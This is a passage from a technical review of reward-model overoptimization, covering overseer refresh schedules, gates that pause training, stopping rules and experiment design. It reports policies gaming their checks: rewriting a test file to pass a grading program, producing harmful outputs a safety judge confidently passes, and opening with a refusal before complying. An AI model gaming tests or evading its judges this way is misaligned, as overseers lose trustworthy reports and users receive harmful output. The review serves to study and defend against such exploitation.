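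A positive signal makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. If the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge ε are +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. Adding an illustrative ε of 0.05 to both changes them to +0.25 and −0.15, so the better response has a stronger effect on the policy than the worse one.

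The paper shows that the nudge prevents the decline, but it does not explain why. One possibility is that equal and opposite signals let both responses become less likely, as long as the worse one declines faster. Probability then moves to outputs that the policy has not sampled and the overseer has not scored. If the policy sampled from its full distribution, adding the same constant to every signal would have no effect on average. But these policies sample only from their five most likely next tokens, so the nudge shifts probability toward those tokens and away from the rest, which are never sampled.

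The nudge changes how the policy learns but not how the reward model is trained. Its success therefore suggests that unstable policy updates, rather than exploitation, caused at least part of the decline. Plotting the reward model's scores during the decline would help settle this, since they should keep rising if the policy is exploiting the reward model.

#### The cost of a shorter period

At 25,600 labels per period, 200,000 labels require about eight retrainings (200,000 / 25,600 = 7.8). Each retraining uses all the labels collected so far, so the later ones take the most compute. The table shows how the total grows if every retraining goes through its labels once and the last one uses all 200,000.

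| Period (batches of 64) | Retrainings | Labels processed in total | Compared with offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 2 | 302,400 | 1.5 times |
| 800 | 4 | 507,200 | 2.5 times |
| 400 | 8 | 916,800 | 4.6 times |
| 200 | 16 | 1,736,000 | 8.7 times |
| 100 | 32 | 3,374,400 | 16.9 times |

When the period between refreshes is already short, halving it nearly doubles the computation, but people don't have to provide more labels. Policy training adds a similar amount of computation, because the periodic schedule also retrains the policy from its starting weights each time. Online updating avoids this repetition, but it also removes the restart that protected the policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

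#### Two rounds on a robot arm

In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of updates while holding the amount of data constant. Their reward model watches recent camera images and predicts the probability p that the robot will complete its task. Its training labels are the outcomes of the robot's attempts. The reward at each step is p − 1, so the robot loses less when success looks more likely and gains nothing by prolonging an attempt.

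Under their refresh schedule, called RLER, the team trained the reward model on 50 attempts by the starting policy, then trained the policy on that model's rewards. They updated the reward model with another 50 attempts, made by the new policy, and then trained the policy again. For the fixed schedule, they trained a reward model once on the same 100 attempts and then trained the policy once, with the same total training budget.

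| Successful attempts out of 50 | Carrot from a moving conveyor | Shuttlecock onto another |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32 | 30 |
| RLER after one round | 35 | 38 |
| RLER after two rounds | 42 | 43 |
| Fixed reward model | 36 | 39 |

RLER did better on both tasks, but the evidence is weak. Over the two tasks together, it succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts, compared with 75 for the fixed schedule, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1 to 21 percentage points. The fixed reward model had already seen attempts by the policy from RLER's first round. The comparison therefore tests whether splitting the training into two rounds helps, and provides little evidence about an overseer that has never seen a later policy's behavior. Wu and colleagues did not measure the gap between predicted and actual success during policy training, so it is unclear whether exploitation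 fell.

### Refreshing without new human labels

Human labels are the main expense of refreshing the overseer. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid this expense by assuming that each policy update improves the policy's answers. After each update, they have the old and new policies answer the same prompts, then train the reward model to score the new policy's answers higher.

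The policy in their experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learned through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The reward model scored five answers to each prompt. The preferred answer was the shortest of those that scored above average, and the rejected one was the answer with the lowest score. This rule keeps the policy from earning higher scores simply by writing longer answers.

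The assumption that the new policy's answers are better will be wrong for some prompts. If they are better 65% of the time, 35% of the labels are wrong. Shi and colleagues therefore drop pairs in which the current reward model scores the new answer more than one standard deviation below the old one. They also mix in pairs that the original reward model labeled, so that the new model doesn't forget its earlier training. Each retraining begins from the original reward model's weights, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments and Asghari and colleagues' periodic schedule. None of these teams tested this choice by itself.

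The prompts came in three parts, two for policy updates and one for updating the reward model between those updates. Ordinary DPO used all three parts for the policy and left the reward model unchanged.

| | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Three rounds of DPO, unchanged reward model | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Mutual-Taught, two policy updates | 54.1% | 38.4% |

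GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, so the judge was independent of the reward model. The updated reward model also seems to have improved in general, not just for one policy. A different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 46.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with the updated reward model and 42.0% when trained with the original. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 70.7% with Mutual-Taught and to 69.7% with the unchanged reward model.

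The two kinds of training pairs had different effects. Without the pairs that compared old and new policies, the policy's scores fell by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, even though the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark hardly changed. Letting the reward model choose the better answer in each pair, instead of assuming the newer policy's answer was better, slightly raised its accuracy on that benchmark but also produced a worse policy on AlpacaEval 2. The assumption evidently added information the reward model did not already have.

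That assumption fails when the policy has learned an exploit. The new policy's answers then contain the exploit more often than the old ones, and the refresh trains the reward model to prefer the new answers. The filter would not remove these pairs, because the current reward model already scores the exploit highly. A human labeler could reverse the labels on these pairs and correct the error. The method is therefore better suited to following a policy that is really improving than to stopping one that has begun to exploit its overseer.

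Shi and colleagues also use the reward model to decide when to stop. They compare saved versions of the new policy with the previous policy on 2,000 prompts, and they end training if the best version wins less than 60% of the time. In a longer run with four policy updates, it went like this:

| Policy update | Win rate according to the reward model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
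| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

The rule rejected the fourth update, which had made the policy worse. But the reward model still preferred the worse policy in 57.7% of comparisons, so a 50% threshold would have let training continue. The team based the 60% threshold on the first update's win rate, and a single run cannot show whether that threshold would work for another policy or reward model.

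## Pausing or stopping the policy when a check fails

When the overseer's measured reliability falls too low, a gate pauses policy optimization and triggers retraining of the overseer. Optimization resumes once retraining has made the overseer reliable again. Retraining on a fixed schedule can come too late, after the policy has spent many updates exploiting the overseer, or too early, while the overseer is still reliable.

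### The gate step by step

In the version below, the measure is on-policy accuracy and the thresholds are only illustrative.

```
good = starting policy

after every N policy updates:
    CHECK: label fresh outputs of the current policy
           a = overseer's agreement with the labels
    if a >= 0.80:
        good = current policy
        CONTINUE
    else:
        PAUSE policy updates
        repeat at most 3 times:
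            RELABEL: collect labels for the paused policy's outputs
            RETRAIN the overseer on old and new labels
            RECHECK: a = agreement on fresh outputs kept out of retraining
            if a > 0.85: leave the loop
        if a <= 0.85:
            STOP the run and keep good
        if the true reward has fallen since good was saved:
            ROLL BACK to good and recheck the overseer on its outputs
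        RESUME
```

With checks of 0.91, 0.88, 0.79 and 0.87, a run would go like this:

| Check | Accuracy | Policy before the check | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | Training | Save a checkpoint and continue |
| 2 | 0.88 | Training | Save a checkpoint and continue |
| 3 | 0.79 | Training | Pause, relabel and retrain the overseer |
| 4 | 0.87 | Paused | Resume, after a rollback if the true reward has fallen |

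The gap between the two thresholds keeps the gate from switching back and forth. At an accuracy of 0.83, training would continue if it were already running but would not resume if it were paused. With a single threshold of 0.80, an overseer whose real accuracy was close to 0.80 would pass and fail more or less at random.

The labels from each check also give an estimate of the true reward, which determines where training resumes. If the true reward was still rising at check 3, the paused policy can continue training. If it had fallen, training should resume from the checkpoint from check 2, because overoptimized policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments often failed to recover even with a better overseer. The retrained overseer then needs one more check, because its passing score of 0.87 was measured on outputs from a policy no longer in use.

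Allowing only three attempts reduces the chance that the overseer passes by luck. Suppose its real accuracy stays at 0.83 after retraining. With 400 labels per recheck, each attempt has about a 13% chance of scoring above 0.85, so three attempts give about a one-in-three chance of resuming with an overseer that is no better. The limit also covers the case where outputs have become harder to judge and people have to decide whether the threshold still makes sense.

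### The cost of false alarms

A check can also fail by chance when the overseer is fine. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one needless pause in 20 independent checks is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Each needless pause uses up a batch of labels and a round of retraining, and leaves hardware idle. Checks that reuse the same prompts are not independent, so fewer runs would have a false alarm, but those that had one would tend to have several.

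A remedy that takes little extra work is to label a second fresh sample whenever a check fails, and to pause only if that sample fails too. This lowers the false-alarm rate per check to 0.25% and the chance of a needless pause in 20 checks to about 5%. It also slows detection. If one sample reveals a real decline 80% of the time, both samples will reveal it only 64% of the time, and the policy trains for another N updates after each miss.

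No published experiment appears to have tested this gate by comparing a run that pauses the policy until the overseer's on-policy accuracy recovers with an otherwise identical run that never pauses. How much a pause helps is therefore unknown. The nearest published methods pause the other model instead of the policy, reject a judge after a trial run, stop training permanently, or weaken the reward without stopping.

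### A trigger that pauses the discriminator

VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way*, has an accuracy trigger that acts on the overseer and not on the policy. VARL combines a program that checks correctness with a discriminator that learns to tell the policy's outputs from demonstrations. The reward is a product:

reward = (1 if the program accepts the output, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration. Only the discriminator trains for the first 20 steps. From then on the policy trains at every step, but the discriminator updates only if its accuracy on the latest batch is below 0.8, so that it does not become too strong.

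A gate that pauses the policy when the overseer's accuracy is low would not suit a discriminator. A discriminator's accuracy falls as the policy improves, so the gate would pause the policy just as it was succeeding.

The discriminator trains only on outputs that the program accepted, since the others get no reward anyway. In each batch, half of the policy outputs are recent and half are sampled at random from all outputs accepted so far.

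One of the three experiments that tested VARL used a grading program that was easy to cheat. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return two files, its solution and a test for it. It was supposed to leave the test file unchanged, but the program ran the solution against whatever test file the policy returned, so the policy could earn the reward by rewriting the test. Running the same solution against the original test gave the true reward.

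With the program as the only source of reward, the policy quickly learned to rewrite the test. Its exploitation rate, the proxy reward minus the true reward, ended above 96% with each of three KL settings, including no penalty. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly matching that of a policy trained on the true reward. Exploitation appeared in the VARL run around step 30 but soon fell back to almost zero.

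A simple calculation suggests why. An ideal discriminator compares how common a kind of output is in the two sources, so D = h / (h + p), where h is its share of the demonstrations and p its share of the policy's accepted outputs. In this task 10% of the demonstrations themselves cheated. If the discriminator could distinguish only exploits from honest answers, D would be:

| Exploits among accepted outputs | D for an exploit | D for an honest answer |
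|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 |

An exploit earns more reward than an honest answer when it is rare and much less when it is common, which fits the rise and fall of exploitation in the VARL run. But by this calculation, the discriminator pushes exploitation toward 10%, the rate in the demonstrations, rather than toward zero. Something else must have lowered the final rate to 1%.

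In the other two tests, VARL preserved qualities that the correctness reward ignored. It raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65% with small edits, whereas a policy trained on unit tests alone rewrote whole programs. For stories, the reward came from a language-model judge instead of a program. More than half of the stories from a policy trained on that judge alone had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human mix, and their win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22% according to a different judge. The discriminator read short descriptions of the stories. When it read the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories varied widely during training.

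The comparison with the program alone is good evidence that the discriminator reduced exploitation. It provides little evidence about the effect of the schedule, because none of the paper's ablations removes the warm-up, the replay or the accuracy trigger. The ablations vary the KL penalty, the discriminator's input and the way the two rewards combine.

### Validating a safety judge

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for deciding whether a judge is fit to supply the reward. Jev is a commercial judge that answers a fixed yes-or-no question with a probability and writes no text. If Jev gives a probability p that a response is harmful, the policy's reward on harmful prompts is 1 − p, and Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p.

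Systems that use such a judge often send its uncertain verdicts to a stronger one. A harmful response that the first judge confidently passes as safe, called a confident miss, never gets that second look. A policy could therefore raise its reward by producing more of them. The protocol looks for this in four stages:

1. Before training, developers fix the wording of the question. They then choose the lowest confidence threshold at which the judge's confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labeled responses. For Jev the threshold was 0.93, and it stayed frozen from then on.
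2. Offline tests on human-labeled responses show which way the judge errs. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one.
3. The policy trains on the judge's scores while two reference judges measure whether confident misses become more common.
4. If the third stage is inconclusive, people label outputs from the end of the run.

#### The share and the amount of passed harm

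The third stage tracks two numbers, both measured on responses to harmful prompts:

share = confident misses / responses that the reference judge calls harmful

amount = confident misses / all responses

In one of the main runs, with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, they moved in opposite directions:

| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Share of these that Jev confidently passed | 14.3% | 18.1% |
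| Amount of passed harm | 1.48% | 0.54% |

Training removed the harm that Jev recognized faster than the harm it missed. The missed share of the remaining harm therefore rose, which looks like exploitation, but the amount of missed harm fell by nearly two thirds. For this reason, the protocol judges a run by the change in the amount. A run passes if the 95% confidence interval for that change is entirely below zero, fails if it is entirely above zero, and goes to human audit if it includes zero. A run also goes to audit if the second reference judge finds a significant rise.

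The team trained 11 policies on Jev's probabilities, varying the base model, the strength of optimization and whether ordinary prompts also earned a reward for helpfulness. As measured by Qwen3Guard, the main reference judge, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11. Seven runs passed and four went to human audit.

The team audited only two of those four. Two annotators labeled 200 outputs from the last 50 steps, including 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. Only 13.3% of those 60 were harmful according to the final labels, so the reference judges had greatly overestimated how much harmful output Jev was passing. But the annotators agreed poorly (Cohen's kappa of 0.21). And because the audit covers only the end of the run, it can estimate how much harmful output Jev still passes but not whether that amount has grown, which was the open question about these runs.

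#### The yes-or-no reward that failed

In two further Llama runs, the team changed only the reward, making it 1 if Jev's probability p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the final success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The untrained policy's rate was 28.7%.

| Reward | Amount of passed harm, first seed | Second seed | Attack success, both seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
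| Probability | 1.48% → 0.54% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 4.0%, 15.3% |
| Yes or no | 2.41% → 3.93% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 16.3%, 16.7% |

The amount rose significantly in both yes-or-no runs, so this reward failed the third stage. The benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem, because attacks still succeeded less often than before training.

This result conflicts with the experiments of Li and colleagues, whose frozen critic held up better with a yes-or-no reward than with a continuous one. The difference may come from what the scores contained. Their critic's raw scores depended on answer length, so a cutoff removed an incentive to exploit length. Jev's probabilities were well calibrated, so a cutoff discarded useful information. The cutoff also gave all eight responses the same reward in 92% of groups, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such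 groups. Neither team tested this explanation, and the evidence for the failure with Jev is two runs of one model.

A second reference judge proved important when the team replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier. Passed harm changed little according to Qwen3Guard's labels, but it rose in both runs according to those of the other reference, gpt-oss-120b. One of these increases, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant. Most of the responses behind that rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, and Qwen3Guard rarely flagged them.

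#### When the judge changes

When a vendor releases a new version of a judge, the protocol calls for repeating the offline tests, checking whether the frozen threshold still meets the 95% rule, and repeating the third stage on a policy trained with the new version. Replacing the judge with a different one requires repeating all four stages.

The threshold changes only if it no longer meets the rule. Jev's next version agreed with the old one on at least 98% of the offline verdicts, and its confident verdicts were 97.3% accurate at the old threshold of 0.93. Choosing the threshold again would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration responses. Rescoring all 4,324 offline responses cost 14 cents, so there is little reason to skip it.

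The protocol accepts or rejects a reward after a trial run but does not pause a run in progress. Lee, Moon and colleagues drew all its criteria, except the rule for choosing the threshold, from these same experiments, so the pass rates are not an independent test of those criteria.

### Rules for stopping the run

The most direct stopping rule is to collect fresh human ratings throughout training and stop when they decline. Because ratings are expensive, researchers have looked for rules that need fewer of them.

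#### Stopping from a bound on the proxy's error

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs no ratings during the run, only a limit on how wrong the proxy reward can be. The paper represents a policy as a vector η that lists how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The policy's average reward is the dot product of η and a vector of rewards R. Each reward function therefore defines a direction, and moving η in that direction increases the policy's average reward under that function.

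Let θ be the largest possible angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward, leaving out any components that no policy can affect. If a training step moves η at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy reward rises by ‖R‖ cos φ per unit of distance. The true reward's direction could be as far as φ + θ from the step. The step is therefore sure to raise the true reward only if φ + θ is less than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. Training should stop as soon as

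(increase in proxy reward) / (distance that η moves) < ‖R‖ sin θ

For a θ of 30°, this happens when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below half of its maximum. For a θ of 10°, training can continue until the gain falls below 17% of its maximum. The angle φ grows during training because the set of possible policies has edges. Once η reaches an edge, it has to follow that edge instead of moving straight toward the proxy's optimum, which can lead it away from the true reward.

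Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small decision problems such as grid worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The rule stops training as soon as any reward function within θ of the proxy could start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

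The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than θ. Developers would have to estimate the angle from labels, and for a language model they would also have to estimate η over an enormous number of possible texts. The rule is therefore more useful for understanding why a decline occurs than for training language models. The paper does suggest a use closer to a gate, in which developers would collect more information about the true reward when the stopping condition is met.

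#### Holding the score at a target

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, let training continue but stop rewarding progress beyond a certain score. They call the proxy reward at which the true reward peaks the *proxy point*. Instead of maximizing the proxy, the policy stays as close as possible to its starting point while keeping its average score v at that target:

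objective = −KL + w(v − target)

The weight w is learned, rising while v is below the target and falling while v is above it. If w can become negative, the policy loses reward for exceeding the target, and its score comes back down. If w can only fall to zero, the policy stops being rewarded for raising the score, but the score may still rise past the target as a side effect of optimizing something else.

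When there are several rewards, each has its own target and weight. The team trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. The best pair of scores for both rewards together differed from the two peaks the team found by optimizing each reward alone, so targets set separately could be wrong.

The constraints improved evaluation scores, but the true reward was an average of other automatic text measures, not human judgment. Finding the targets also requires measuring the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues first trained several policies past the point where their true reward peaked, then developed a method that adjusts the targets within a single run by checking the true reward periodically. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the constraint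 to a single learned reward model, and also found the target by training policies without a KL penalty and scoring them with a gold model. A target found this way is valid only for that version of the overseer, because retraining changes what a given score means.

#### Stopping after repeated declines

*EvalStop* (2026) is a rule for cloud platforms where many training jobs share processors. It ends a job after its evaluation score falls k times in a row, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other jobs.

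A larger k reduces false alarms but delays the stop. Suppose a policy's real quality has leveled off and only noise moves its evaluation scores. Any order of k + 1 scores is then equally likely, so the chance that they decline every time is 1/(k + 1)!, which is one in six for k = 2 and one in 24 for k = 3. A long plateau will probably trigger a stop eventually, which does little harm if the policy has finished improving. But a policy that has begun to decline trains for at least k more evaluation periods before it is stopped, so it matters to have a saved checkpoint to return to.

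In a simulation with 64 processors, the rule stopped 99% of the jobs that were exploiting their reward and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of the jobs it stopped, 98% were exploiting their reward, and it cut wasted computation by 22%. Simpler rules either stopped 65% of healthy jobs or missed more than half of the exploiting ones. But real policies may not decline as steadily as the simulated ones, and the results assume that the evaluation score tracks the true reward.

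### Weakening the reward without stopping

A pause stops all learning, including learning from prompts on which the overseer is still reliable. Softer controls reduce the influence of suspect rewards while the rest of training continues.

#### Reacting to drift

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a frozen preference model that compares answers along three learned dimensions. The dimensions have no fixed meaning, but one might reflect helpfulness and another factual accuracy. A policy that exploits one dimension should produce answers that differ mostly along it. The team therefore records each dimension's share of the total variance in scores, s, and measures how far the shares have moved since the start:

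drift = Σ s(now) × ln[s(now) / s(start)]

If the three shares start equal and move to 65%, 20% and 15%, the drift is 0.21, just above the trigger of 0.2. The controller lowers the weight of the dominant dimension to 0.61 and raises the others to 1.11 and 1.28. It also multiplies the KL penalty coefficient by 1.5. If the drift stays above 0.2, the coefficient reaches its limit, 20 times the starting value, after eight adjustments. Once the drift falls below 0.2, the coefficient shrinks by 1% per adjustment and takes about 300 adjustments to return from the limit to its starting value.

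None of this requires labels. The team compared runs with and without the controller over five epochs, using preference models of two sizes. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2B | On | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
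| 8B | Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8B | On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

Both policies peaked at the second epoch and then lost eight or nine points without the controller, but stayed within a point of their best scores with it. Of the published experiments, this one comes closest to testing a gate, because the controller responds to a measurement taken during training and the runs with and without it otherwise use the same settings.

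It is hard to explain why the controller had already made a difference of almost four points by the end of the third epoch, when the drift in the uncontrolled runs was still below the trigger, at 0.18 with the smaller preference model and 0.11 with the larger one. Even a trigger of 0.4 gave a score 2.8 points higher than no controller. The drift may have been higher earlier in the epoch, or part of the difference may be chance, since the paper gives a single score for each setting. The gap of more than eight points at the fifth epoch is more convincing, and the drift with the larger model had reached 0.27 by then.

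With a trigger of 0.05, the controller acted too early, and the policy scored 52.4% after three epochs, slightly worse than with no controller. The variance also shifts when the policy is learning something useful, so a sensitive trigger suppresses useful learning too. Drift also cannot reveal an exploit that raises the scores on all three dimensions without changing their shares of the variance.

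#### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model for most comparisons and send those with high uncertainty to a slower, stronger judge (*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*). On reward-model benchmarks, this did much better than sending the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. It also improved policies in reinforcement learning.

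Routing by uncertainty, which sends an overseer's doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge, can correct those verdicts but not the overseer's confident errors. Lee, Moon and colleagues tested a version of it with Jev, using GPT-4o mini as the stronger judge. Among the responses where Jev was uncertain, GPT-4o mini flagged seven of the nine that people had labeled harmful, but also 58% of the harmless ones. On Llama, the resulting policies refused more borderline requests and were not clearly safer.

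The ten confident misses in the human audit would never have reached the stronger judge, and sending them anyway would hardly have helped. GPT-4o mini caught none of the ten, and two much more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one each. Lowering the confidence threshold would increase confident misses. Raising Jev's threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 cut them from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but it would have sent 63% of all responses to the second judge.

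#### Withholding the reward for single questions

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies what amounts to a gate to each question separately. The policy answers a math problem 32 times. Ordinary majority voting would reward the most common answer, but here a second model, trained on a small set of labeled problems and then frozen, checks that answer first. If it rejects the answer, it checks the second most common one. If it rejects both, all 32 attempts get a reward of zero, so GRPO gets no training signal from that question until it comes up again.

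On 92,160 answers from one training run, the method gave 73% fewer rewards to wrong answers than majority voting would have. It gave 98% as many rewards to correct answers, and 82% as many questions still provided a learning signal. In all nine settings tested, policies trained this way ended up more accurate than those trained on majority votes. For example, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 56.1% to 59.4% with the larger of two checking models.

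The comparison does not separate the effect of withholding rewards from that of switching to the second answer. Withholding rewards also means that a policy that keeps giving unacceptable answers to a question may never learn to solve it. The frozen checking model can also become outdated.

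## Testing whether a schedule reduced exploitation

A new schedule may reduce exploitation of the overseer for reasons other than the timing of updates. It may use more labels or better ones, train the policy less, or keep the policy closer to its starting point. A fair test needs a control for each of these.

The test also has to measure the true reward, because a schedule can reduce exploitation by keeping the policy from learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), every countermeasure held exploitation below 20% on a number puzzle, but only two preserved the policy's ability to solve it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports both exploitation and coding ability. It also repeats the training in an environment where cheating is impossible, to see whether a countermeasure harms ordinary learning.

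### Controls for the four confounds

More labels make an overseer harder to exploit, regardless of when they are added. Every schedule in a comparison should therefore get the same total number of labels, as in Wolf and colleagues' constant-size data sets. That total has to include labels used to check the overseer, because otherwise a gated schedule uses information that the other schedules don't have.

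Miao and colleagues used their outlier measure to decide when to stop training. Stopping early substantially raised the win rate of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, and that policy also beat one trained with a KL penalty. A gate that leaves less time for policy training could therefore produce the same benefit without improving the overseer. Giving every policy the same number of updates controls for this.

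The test must also run for enough training steps for exploitation to appear. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) penalized a policy when a monitor detected hacking. Two versions of the penalty kept hacking low for roughly 300 steps. With further training, one version failed in all three random seeds and the other in one of three.

**KL divergence.** In the example curve from the first section, the true reward peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats and is back to zero at 55. Suppose a run with a frozen overseer ends at 55 nats, and a run with a new schedule ends at 7.4 nats with a true reward of 1.30. The new schedule's final reward is far higher, but the frozen run had a slightly higher reward, 1.36, when it passed 7.4 nats. Plotting true reward against KL divergence for whole runs shows this.

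The comparison works only if all runs use the same training algorithm and measure KL from the same policy. Gao and colleagues warn that different optimization methods use very different amounts of KL for the same gain, and that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) controls for a related problem. One of its methods periodically resets the KL penalty's reference policy, which also lets the trained policy move further in total. The comparison kept the original reference policy and divided the penalty coefficient by i in iteration i. This weaker penalty helped, but less than the resets did, so the extra freedom to move did not explain the whole gain.

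**Label source.** Updating an overseer on labels from an answer key gives it better information, not just newer information. The control is a training setup that uses these anchor labels directly as the reward. Cooper's rule-only setup came within about half a point of the one with a co-trained overseer, so the overseer added little.

Asghari and colleagues found a larger benefit from having an overseer. They also tried updating the policy directly from the simulated labelers' choices, without a reward model. The best version of this method improved somewhat on the offline schedule but was not competitive with the online one. A likely reason is that the reward model can score responses that no labeler has compared.

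### A design with five arms

The design below applies all four controls. Every run has 1,200 policy updates, 256 outputs per update and 12,000 labels. The numbers are illustrative.

| Arm | Labels before policy training | Labels for scheduled checks | Later labels | When the overseer retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 12,000 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Fixed period | 6,000 | 0 | 3 × 2,000 | After updates 300, 600 and 900 |
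| Triggered | 6,000 | 9 × 320 | 3 × 1,040 | When on-policy accuracy is too low |
| Random | 6,000 | 9 × 320 | 3 × 1,040 | At random check times |
| Labels as reward | 0 | 0 | 12,000 | No overseer |

The triggered arm checks the overseer every 120 updates. Each check uses 320 labels and can detect a five-point shortfall from the required accuracy of 90%. If the overseer fails, policy training pauses while the overseer retrains on 720 new labels and all the older ones, including those from past checks. The overseer is then tested on another 320 labels, and if it still fails, it is retrained again immediately. After three retrainings, policy training resumes whether or not the overseer has recovered, because every policy in the experiment has to complete 1,200 updates. A real gate would stop the run instead.

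If the trigger causes fewer than three refreshes, the triggered run leaves some labels unused. For each seed, the triggered run should therefore go first, and the other arms should use the same number of labels as it did.

A pause leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so any benefit has to come from retraining the overseer or from retraining it at the right moment. The random arm separates these two effects. It collects the same check labels as the triggered arm but pauses at random check times, regardless of the results. Each random run pauses as often as the triggered run with the same seed and uses the same retraining. If the triggered arm does no better than the random arm, the trigger has no value beyond the retraining it causes.

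Random pauses can bunch together, so a trigger that beats them might not beat an evenly spaced schedule. The fixed-period arm tests this. It uses all its later labels for retraining rather than for checks or rechecks. Comparing it with the frozen arm shows whether fresh labels help more than the same number of labels on the starting policy's outputs.

Research on ordinary prediction models suggests that the trigger could do worse than a periodic schedule. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared periodic and triggered schedules with the same retraining budget on changing data streams. For models that learned only during retraining, the periodic schedule did better by 8.6 to 16 percentage points on synthetic data when the change was abrupt or gradual. Triggers did better only when the data switched back and forth between two states. Triggers based on the error rate used most of their budget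 responding to noise before the real change began.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is loose because a policy moves toward its overseer's errors, while Dasari's data did not change in response to the model. The outdated model also stayed in use during retraining, but a gate pauses policy optimization.

Valli and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, used a control similar to the random arm. They compared their learned trigger with a fixed schedule that updated at the same rate, and the trigger still led to better predictions of flight delays. However, all the models performed close to chance, so the control design is more useful than the result.

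In the arm without an overseer, 12,000 labels cover ten outputs per update. The other arms can score all 307,200 outputs because the overseer generalizes from its labels. If a program can label outputs at almost no cost, a second version of the arm without an overseer can have every output labeled, to show how well the policy would do without overseer errors.

#### Measuring the outcome

A reference judge scores 1,000 outputs from each policy every 120 updates. The judge must be separate from the source of the training and check labels. Its scores don't count toward the 12,000 because they don't influence any run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an inexpensive way to get such a judge by splitting the preference data in half and training a reward model on each half, one for training the policy and the other for testing it. But the two halves come from the same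 labelers and kinds of output, so the models may share errors.

The main outcome is the true reward after 1,200 updates, and the second is how much the gap between proxy and true reward grows. Because retraining can shift an overseer's scores, each version's scores should be recentered so that the starting policy's outputs average zero. With rubric rewards, the exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues used can supplement the gap.

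A pilot run should first confirm that the frozen overseer becomes outdated, because this does not always happen. Li and colleagues' frozen critic, for example, kept its ranking accuracy. In such a case, a refresh has little to correct, and a tie between schedules would not show how they perform when the overseer does become outdated.

#### How many seeds

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 coding runs with loopholes in the reward. They defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of the outputs exploited a loophole. For each of eight training recipes, they repeatedly split ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average, although the runs differed only in random seed. If exploitation starts 20% later in five runs with a schedule, the schedule may therefore have had no effect.

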